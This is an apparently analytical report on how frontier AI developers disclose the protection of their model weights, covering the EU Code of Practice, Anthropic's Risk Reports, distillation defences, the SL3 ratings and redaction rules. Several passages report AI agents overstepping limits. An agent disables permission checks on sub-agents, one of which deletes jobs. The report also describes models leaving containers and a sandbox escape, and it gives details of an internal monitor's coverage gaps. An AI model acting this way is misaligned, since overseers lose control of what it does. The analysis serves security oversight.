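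In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September threat report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in the report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it was a distillation case. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of that case as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign".

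According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 15 accounts would reach 10,000 transcripts if one exchange counts as one transcript. A limit per account therefore shows very little on its own, and a developer should also report how many exchanges a group of linked accounts made before it cut them off.

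Anthropic tested its defences against copying by training other models on transcripts from its service and measuring how much they improved. One defence summarises the model's reasoning before customers see it, and another uses a small model to rewrite some of the text that Fable 5 produces between actions. The defences clearly reduced the other models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. A bug also weakened one of them on part of the service for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

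This is a better measure than a count of banned accounts, because it shows how much of the model's ability a distiller could still copy. But a Model Report should give results for coding separately from those for hacking and biology. The Code is concerned with harm to the public, which may follow if a rival becomes better at designing pathogens, whereas a rival that improves at ordinary programming costs Anthropic money. A single combined result would let a developer present commercial protection as a safety measure.

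Distillation can have a similar result to theft, since someone else ends up running a model with some of the original's abilities and without its developer's filters. But the defences that work against distillation are misuse safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, screen for distillation attempts as well as requests about biology and hacking.

The results therefore belong mainly in the part of the Model Report on safety mitigations. The security part should cover any distillation that used stolen credentials or a flaw in the developer's systems, as the contractors' key would have allowed. It should also consider how distillation and weight theft interact. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities become harder. A developer that greatly improves its defences against distillation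 should reconsider which attackers its Security Goal covers, because some attackers who can no longer distil the model may try to steal its weights instead.

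## What frontier developers report about their security

Model Reports go to the AI Office, so everyone else has to judge a developer's security by what it chooses to publish. In the Oxford study *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched passages from the safety policies and model descriptions of more than a dozen companies to the measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

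By April 2025, most of the measures in the forthcoming Code had some precedent in the industry. The study shows that companies had written about these subjects, but not that they had done what they described. A single sentence about testing could count as a match for a measure, just as a full set of test results could, and Stelling and colleagues warned readers not to treat a match as compliance.

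### Six developers compared

The table below draws on different kinds of documents. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe protections already in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework are policies that mostly set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. DeepSeek's entry comes from the technical report on its R1 model. Companies revise these documents, so each row describes only the version dated in that row.

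| Developer and document | Attacker named | Level claimed | Controls listed | Departures from Appendix 4 explained | Outside review of security | Remaining risk stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports, February and August 2026 | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Its own ASL-3, no RAND level | Ten | No | Mentions SOC 2 and ISO standards, gives no findings | Cannot stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state attackers |
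| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No specific class | Its own "High" standard, no RAND level | Types of control, such as layered defences | Older than the final Code | Lists independent audits as a control | No estimate |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Only through RAND's levels | Recommends SL2 to SL4, claims none | No detailed list | No | None stated | One company's security does less good if others lag behind |
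| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No specific class | None | Limits on who has access | Older than the final Code | None stated | No estimate |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | None | No detailed list | No | None stated | No estimate |
| DeepSeek, R1 technical report, January 2025 | None | None | None | Older than the final Code | None | None, and anyone can download the weights |

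Google DeepMind is the only one of the six developers to use RAND's scale. It recommends security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but does not claim to have reached any of them. It recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but only SL2 for models that could significantly help someone build a biological weapon. SL2 does not cover the criminal syndicates and insiders that a Security Goal must cover, so the goal in Google's Model Reports has to be stricter than its 2025 recommendation for biology.

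xAI makes the boldest claim in the table. It wrote that its information security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This is a claim about results, which is what a Security Goal should lead to, but xAI gave no tests to support it. "Motivated" also says very little about strength, since a bored teenager can be as motivated as a syndicate of ten professionals.

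Meta promised to protect models at its highest risk level from hacking and exfiltration "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could therefore omit a protection that costs too much, even for the models whose theft would do the most damage. It also promised to stop developing such a model, but the existing weights could still be stolen.

OpenAI's framework lists types of control without saying where they apply. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* is more concrete. It summarises a Financial Times report from July 2025 that describes fingerprint scanners, tighter limits on which employees could know about sensitive projects, and a "deny-by-default" rule that required approval for any outside connection. The protection such a rule gives depends on which connections are approved, as the escape from OpenAI's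 sandbox showed a year later.

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, which removed the need to steal them. Security still matters before such a release because an intruder could alter the weights, and everyone who downloaded them would get the altered version.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game, or that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not game if they decided to. That is probably true of reports made up of intentions and descriptions. Figures for coverage and test results are harder to game, because a wrong figure is a false statement of fact and the AI Office can ask for the records behind it. The six rows contain hardly any such figures.

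### Anthropic's reports from May 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic has the longest public record of the six developers. It has described its protection of weights in at least five reports since May 2025, including its risk update for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three of these reports show how its account has changed.

In the first, the May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed six kinds of attack:

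- compromising employees' devices
- attacking suppliers
- breaking into offices or coercing staff
- attacking servers in the cloud
- turning limited access into wider access
- moving the data out

Anthropic then connected some of its protections to these attacks. For example, it allowed only approved programs to run on company devices, which makes it harder to take over an engineer's laptop with malicious software. It had added more than 100 new controls and described four of them in some detail. This is roughly the kind of argument the Code calls for, and Anthropic published it two months before the Code was final.

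The report also called Anthropic's limits on outgoing data "preliminary". Anthropic expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. In May 2025, therefore, a thief who had gained access to the weights might well have been able to remove them before anyone noticed. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

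Anthropic gave much less evidence that its controls worked. It listed red-team exercises and penetration tests among its measures but gave no results. Outside auditors had made "important suggestions" about the design of the controls, but the report did not describe the suggestions or what Anthropic changed. The most precise figure was that 5.2% of employees worked in security or related jobs, just within the 5% to 10% that Anthropic's policy had anticipated. That figure measures staffing, and a company can raise it by counting more jobs as related to security.

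The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report takes up less than two of the report's 104 pages. The August report is 186 pages long, and the last column here is based on ai.rud.is's summary of its equivalent appendix.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it plans to stop | Criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies; unsophisticated insiders | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies |
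| Why it leaves out advanced state attackers | The model should not add much to their ability to do harm | Stopping them would take more investment than it had achieved | No frontier developer can stop them yet |
| Controls described | Four in detail, out of more than 100 new ones | Ten | The same ten |
| Redactions marked in the list of controls | None | One | Six |

The change in the second row matters most. In 2025 Anthropic argued that it did not need to stop a state that specifically targeted it, because such a state would gain little from the model. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against such attackers, and against sophisticated insiders, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A regulator can check the 2025 argument by testing the model. Since the 2026 statement admits a shortfall, the regulator should respond by asking for a schedule for fixing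 it.

Anthropic made this admission about itself six months before the August report, though newspapers treated it as coming from that report. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. ai.rud.is describes the August appendix in the same way, so Gupta's account seems accurate. The August report added the claim that no other frontier developer's security was good enough either. This claim deserves less weight because Anthropic knows far less about its rivals' security than about its own.

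In August, Anthropic also gave two reasons why the problem will get harder. It is bringing new computing capacity online at several providers, some of which are further along with their security than others, and it expects models' capabilities to improve faster than defences. A developer can quantify the first reason by reporting how many sites hold its weights now and how many it expects to add in the next six months.

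The ten published controls are sensible. One rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid, so a criminal cannot use an engineer's stolen login from a home computer. Another requires holders of powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working. That one-hour limit is the only figure in the list. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" and says its limits on outgoing data make theft slower and easier to detect. Without the combined limit and the detection time, readers cannot tell whether a theft would take a few hours or a year.

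The list also does not specify where the controls apply. An inventory elsewhere in the February report shows that Anthropic served its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that such partners must implement equivalent controls, but the February appendix gives no coverage figure for any of the ten controls, either for direct service or for any of the three clouds.

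The list was the same in August, although Anthropic had released much more capable models in the meantime. Anthropic may have strengthened all ten protections, since a control can keep its name while its settings change. By August it had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers know that at least six protections have some limitation, but they can't tell whether the limitations are trivial or serious.

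Anthropic can report better evidence than the appendix on weight security, which has no figures like those the February report gives for a monitor of coding agents inside the company. The monitor, itself an AI model, looks for harmful behaviour by the agents. In one test it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least 10% of the agents' code changes and commands. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filtered and summarised, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. These figures are not especially flattering, but they let an outsider see that the weak point was coverage rather than the monitor's ability to recognise an attack.

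According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

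If an agent had copied a file instead of deleting jobs, there might have been nothing for anyone to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

The incident also exposes a problem with Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders", the subject of the 2025 dispute over its policy. An AI agent that works permanently on a system that processes weights fits the definition of a sophisticated insider, so the policy, read literally, does not require the weight protections to stop it. Anthropic considers self-exfiltration in its chapter on sabotage by models, but a Security Goal under the Code would have to deal with human and AI insiders in one place.

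Outsiders have examined parts of this record. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different chapter of the February report and does not address weight security, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its own conclusion. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review, had not requested one for the August report.

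Anthropic's public Security Goal leaves out insiders with access, but this doesn't prove that the company is breaking the Code. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it meets the Code and California's law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Risk Reports implement its voluntary policy. The company could therefore give the AI Office a stricter Security Goal than the public one. In that case the public reports understate what it has promised; otherwise, its goal falls short of Measure 6.1.

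### The ratings reported in December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not independently verify the story. The two people may have seen the same document, in which case they are not independent sources. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said on the record that she thought neither company was fully at SL3, and that even SL3 was well below what a company needs against a state like China.

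The rating adds little to what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic excludes the insiders closest to the weights from the threats it covers, which by RAND's definition puts it below SL3 regardless of how many of the listed controls it has. It also limits how fast data can leave, a protection that RAND's 2024 list requires in hardware at SL4. A company can evidently be ahead of a level in one respect and behind it in another, and a single rating does not show this.

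The rating is both more informative and harder to check in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI has published less about its own defences.

In the replies that ProtoThema reports, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating. Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that needs cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security is one of its main priorities and that its layers of protection include AI tools. Both replies are compatible with a rating of SL2, SL3 or SL4.

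The press accounts leave out the assessors' names and methods. A reader would need to know these, and also when the assessors did the work. RAND published its 262 controls for SL3 on 25 August 2026, so an earlier assessment must have relied on the 2024 list or on something else. An assessment from the summer would also be out of date if Anthropic has since rebuilt the systems that hold its best models. The equal ratings are evidence that the two companies are equally secure only if the same people assessed both by the same method, which is unclear.

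The accounts do not report any theft, which is mildly reassuring at most.

A state could gain more from stealing a model now than when Anthropic first excluded targeted state attacks. Gupta reports that, according to US officials, the two companies had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. The officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Still, intelligence agencies may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a model that helped decrypt them would be very valuable to those agencies. Anthropic's 2025 argument that a state would gain little from stealing its model would therefore be hard to defend, though the company had already stopped relying on it.

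Rosen and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, draw somewhat different conclusions. Neuberger thinks the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Rosen stresses what the government would have to provide, such as classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. She also expects stronger protection to slow the companies down, because it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access.

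### Amodei's delay and the 18,000 fixes

Anthropic had announced a slowdown of this kind four days before the Financial Times story. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

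The security measures in the essay are more substantial than any in the August list. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes highly restricted computing clusters for training and running the most sensitive models. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments, which would also protect its algorithmic secrets. It is replacing outside software with its own, written with Claude's help. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

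Restricted clusters could do more for security than repairs, because they remove routes to the weights. How much they help depends on which copies of the weights they hold. If Anthropic keeps a model in such a cluster during training and then copies it to ordinary data centres to serve customers, a thief can wait and steal the copy. The next Risk Report should state what share of the copies of each model's weights is in restricted clusters, and how many people and agents can access those clusters.

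Replacing outside software with in-house code removes suppliers whom an attacker could compromise. However, thousands of other companies have often used and repaired the old software for years, so the new code will have had far less scrutiny. Replacing software would also not necessarily have stopped Cathedral, which got in through business software that other companies supply. Anthropic is less likely to replace a payroll system than a programming library with its own code.

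Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Its main purpose is to slow down AI systems that improve their successors without human involvement. The wait also helps security, because it gives the company time to test a model before research work gives it an insider's access.

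The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously. Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real disadvantage. The delay also suggests that Anthropic's protections in November did not meet its own standard for the next model. But RAND allows six to 12 months for introducing its SL3 controls, so Anthropic can only have used the six weeks to finish work that was already well under way.

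Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that attracted attention. It could be impressive or alarming, because the count depends on how hard the company looked, how insecure its systems were and what it counted as an issue. A company that never looked would report zero, and if 3,000 computers run the same outdated program, one company may record one issue and another 3,000.

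Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, the number mostly reflects what the tools can find, and it does not show whether Anthropic is more or less secure than a competitor that used them.

A thief cares about how many flaws are left. A developer can estimate this by having a second team search independently and counting the flaws that both teams found. If the first search finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. If Anthropic's first search found exactly 18,000 flaws and a second search found 1,000, the estimated total would be 18 million divided by the number of flaws found in both.

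| Flaws in the second search that the first had already found | Estimated total | Estimated number that neither search found |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 20,000 | 1,900 |
| 600 | 30,000 | 11,600 |
| 300 | 60,000 | 41,300 |

In every row, Anthropic could truthfully announce that it had fixed 18,000 issues. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent, but neither is quite true. Both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, and if they use the same AI model, they will also miss the flaws it misses. The real number left is therefore probably higher than the estimate. Ideally, the second team would have different people and tools.

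The total would still count all flaws equally, though one flaw in the system that releases encryption keys could matter more than 10,000 in the system for booking meeting rooms. Changes to the software also introduce new flaws. If a company fixes 400 flaws a week while its engineers and agents introduce 500, its count of fixes rises even as its security gets worse.

Northmere, the invented developer, could report in a few lines that in October it searched the 90 systems from which someone could reach the weights and found 600 flaws, 14 of them serious. The oldest serious flaw had existed for 11 months, and the last repair took nine days. After the repairs, testers repeated the attacks on all 14, and one still worked. A separate search by an outside firm found 50 flaws, of which Northmere already knew 40. The formula then gives a total of 750 flaws, about 140 of which nobody has found yet.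 These figures are harder to quote than 18,000, but an official could compare them with those for April.

The delay needs a similar test. Amodei has said that training will start when the company is satisfied, but a company that has just sold shares to the public will be under pressure to start on schedule. Anthropic could make the decision easier to trust by publishing its conditions before January. One condition could be that two outside teams, each given an ordinary engineer's access to the new clusters for four weeks, both fail to take a decoy copy of the weights.

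## Who sees the report, and what may be withheld

A detailed report lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but some of the same details could show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. If Anthropic publishes its conditions for training the next model, for example, thieves can read them too. This risk gives a developer with poor security a respectable excuse for publishing very little, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding details to protect its systems or to hide their flaws.

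### What attackers could learn

The case for keeping an item secret depends on how quickly the developer could change it if it were exposed. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it, because only the key needs to be secret. That standard would let a developer publish nearly everything, but while a developer can replace a leaked key in minutes, a flaw may take two months to repair and a data centre may stand for 20 years.

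| Item | Does publishing it help attackers? | Can secrecy hide a failure? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers the developer plans to stop | Very little | Yes, a goal too weak for the model | Publish |
| Security level reached | A little | Yes | Publish |
| Share of systems covered | Very little, without the names of the others | Yes, a protection that exists on 5% of servers | Publish the number |
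| Unpatched weakness | A great deal | Yes, if the secrecy has no end date | Publish the count now and the details after repair |
| Layout of a cluster | A great deal, for years | Yes, but few readers could spot the failure | Show only to the AI Office and assessors |

When a developer lists the attackers it can stop, readers can also infer which ones it can't. Anthropic has said publicly that it cannot stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state attackers. Insiders already know its controls better than any reader does, and a state can find out by trying, but the public can learn this only if Anthropic discloses it.

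Publishing security levels could steer thieves towards the least protected developer. If four developers announced SL3 and a fifth announced SL2, the fifth could expect more attacks. But serious attackers probably choose a target mainly for its models, and they can probe its defences without a published level. Customers need the published level to compare developers, and their complaints may push the fifth to improve.

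Publishing coverage figures is less risky than it looks, because the figures alone give a thief little help. Northmere, the invented developer, had unencrypted weights at three of its 412 storage locations. A thief who knew only that number and checked locations at random would need about 103 tries on average to find one of the three, while a thief who knew their names would need one. If half the locations held unencrypted weights, a random search would take about two tries on average, whether or not the figure was published.

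Researchers who find a flaw in another company's software commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A developer could set itself a similar deadline. Northmere planned to encrypt the three locations by 30 November, so its public report in October could give the number of locations and the planned date, and its next report could describe the locations. If Northmere missed the date, it should say so publicly, because otherwise it could keep a weakness secret forever by never fixing it.

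Details that are harmless on their own can help an attacker when combined. The number of people who can load the weights doesn't identify anyone, but a thief could combine it with job titles on a networking site and the name of the vetting company. Northmere could test for this by giving its draft public report to a red team and asking which sentences helped them plan an attack.

### The Code's two tiers

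Under Measure 7.7 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, a developer may redact the AI Office's copy of the Model Report only where national security laws require it, and these need not be European laws. If the American government classified part of a company's defences, the company might have to leave that part out, and Measure 7.7 does not require it to mark or explain the gap.

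Incident reports have a narrower exception. Measure 9.2 allows redactions only where other EU law makes them necessary. An American developer might therefore have to withhold a classified protection from its Model Report and then, after a theft, explain to the AI Office how that protection failed, though in practice it would probably obey the US government and withhold the details in both cases.

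The public sees much less. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their mitigations. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

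Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides what it is necessary to publish, so the developer will normally judge first, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that little is necessary. There is a fairly good argument that it must publish at least which attackers it plans for, because outside researchers cannot assess the risk of theft without that information.

However, the required contents of the summary, which are high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations, don't expressly include the Security Goal. A developer could therefore list encryption, background checks and access controls without naming any attackers, even though the names are among the safest things to publish.

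By early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a document labelled as its Measure 10.2 security summary. This doesn't show that anyone has broken the Code, which doesn't require a label. A system card or Risk Report could serve as the summary, and some developers may have concluded that they didn't need to publish one. But if a public document doesn't mention confidential computing, for example, a reader can't tell whether the company lacks it or removed any mention of it from the summary.

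Readers also cannot assume that a company that signed the Code has every listed protection. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, written soon after the Code came out, accepts that signatories may need time to implement the measures in Commitment 6. The AI Office promised to treat those that had not yet finished as acting in good faith. That was reasonable in 2025, but a public summary should now state which protections are still unfinished.

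### Anthropic's redaction rules

Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than the Code on marking redactions. In section 3.5 of version 3.4, Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason for each. The reasons can include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Without this rule, readers of the August report might not know that Anthropic had removed caveats on six of its security controls.

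The rule does not help with facts that Anthropic never wrote down. The August report moderately reassured thezvi because the company had volunteered alarming facts, but this assumes that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Voluntary disclosure also has the perverse effect of giving newspapers much more to quote from Anthropic, such as its admissions about insiders and states, than from companies that publish less.

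At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. This makes it harder for Anthropic to mislead the public, because many people could notice. It also means that at least 200 people know the caveats on specific controls. The risk is probably worth taking, but Anthropic should include those readers when it plans for insider threats.

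Section 3.6 requires an outside review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgement. The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

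When a review takes place, the terms are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of the hidden material bears on their disagreements with the company. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

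The first condition may now apply. Anthropic's threshold includes an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. thezvi's *AI #193* quotes a warning in the company's share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But the policy requires a review when a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no current model has. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, so the company will soon have to decide how to interpret the requirement.

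Even if Anthropic accepts that the first condition applies, it could deny the second. Hiding six caveats makes the security appendix hard to judge, but a reader may still be able to assess the report's overall conclusions about risk. The reviewers in a mandatory review might also lack the right skills, because the policy requires significant expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities but not in protecting networks or buildings. Anthropic can divide the report among several reviewers, so it could add a security firm for the appendix on weights, but that firm might not meet the policy's criteria.

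### Letters from members of Congress

In April 2026, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nine AI companies nine questions each, with answers due by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked how each company vets people with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals have such access to weights. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. The total number of people with access would be more useful than the number from one country, since a thief can bribe or threaten an employee of any nationality.

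Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in autumn 2026. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked about their defences against such theft. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper, reports his warning that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Khanna considered theft by a hostile non-state group a possible danger to all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published a reply since.

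Khanna's question about attempts is hard to answer safely. An attacker who made five attempts and reads that the company detected three from the attacker's country learns that at least two went undetected. A yearly total for all attackers would reveal much less.

The replies to another set of letters are public. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies answered, but neither released the logs he had requested. He complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not addressed how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, whether it had told anyone about those events, or which internal systems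 a compromised model could reach.

Anthropic had a good reason not to publish the list of reachable systems, since the list would help an intruder find targets. Raw logs are also sensitive because they can contain passwords, working attack methods and information about the victims. But the number of times a model left its container would help an attacker very little, and it is the figure that best shows whether the containers work. Casar's office posted both companies' replies online, so a company has to assume that anything it writes to a member of Congress may reach an attacker. It therefore has reason to offer the sensitive parts in a closed briefing instead, but it should still report the count.

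### Publishing a verdict without the details

A developer can let outsiders judge the result of an assessment without showing them all the evidence. The simplest way is to publish a security level with its exceptions. Northmere had 249 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and could name the other 13 in its Model Report. Naming them publicly would show thieves what to try, so the public version could instead list six missing controls in physical security, four in staff vetting and three in logging, with a completion date for each group.

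A reader of this version has to trust Northmere's count, its tests of the 249, and its choice of groups. A group labeled "physical security" could include a missing sign-in sheet or an unlocked server room.

An outside assessor can reduce that doubt by reading the full evidence and publishing a verdict on it. METR has done this several times for risks from models' own behaviour and from automated research, but not for the protection of weights. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it saw both the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers could see where they had to trust METR.

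An assessor can say in one sentence whether redacted information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that, except where noted, none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions. A security assessor could do the same for the six hidden caveats in Anthropic's August report. For example, it could write that it had read all six and that two would matter against a criminal syndicate. Readers would then know whether the caveats were trivial, but a thief still wouldn't know which controls they affect.

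The reader of such a verdict has to trust that the assessor is skilled and independent and that the developer showed it everything relevant. An assessor can compare a redacted report with the full one, but it can't see what the full one leaves out unless it has access to the underlying systems, as embedded evaluators partly do. The developer's influence over the text also matters. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that the removals had not affected the conclusions or tone. He considered the review process reasonable partly because METR had not intended the evaluation as a robust form of formal oversight. If regulators are to rely on a verdict, the developer's review of the text would need stricter terms.

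Classified review by a government requires the most trust from the public, who may learn only that a review took place, or may not learn of it at all. Its advantages are that intelligence agencies know more than any private assessor about how states attack, and that a developer can show them an unpatched weakness without publishing it.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, created the nearest existing example, a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process assesses what a model can do, not how well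 its developer protects the weights.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government met its August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

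De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to this degree of secrecy. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI. She argues that without published criteria and deadlines, the outcome depends on officials' discretion and often on politics. While the government was developing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

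A classified review of weight security could follow the export-control precedent. The government could publish which class of attacker it tested against, what share of weight-holding systems it examined, when it did the review, and whether the developer passed, while keeping the attack methods secret. Readers would still have to trust that officials were willing to fail a company whose models their own agencies use.
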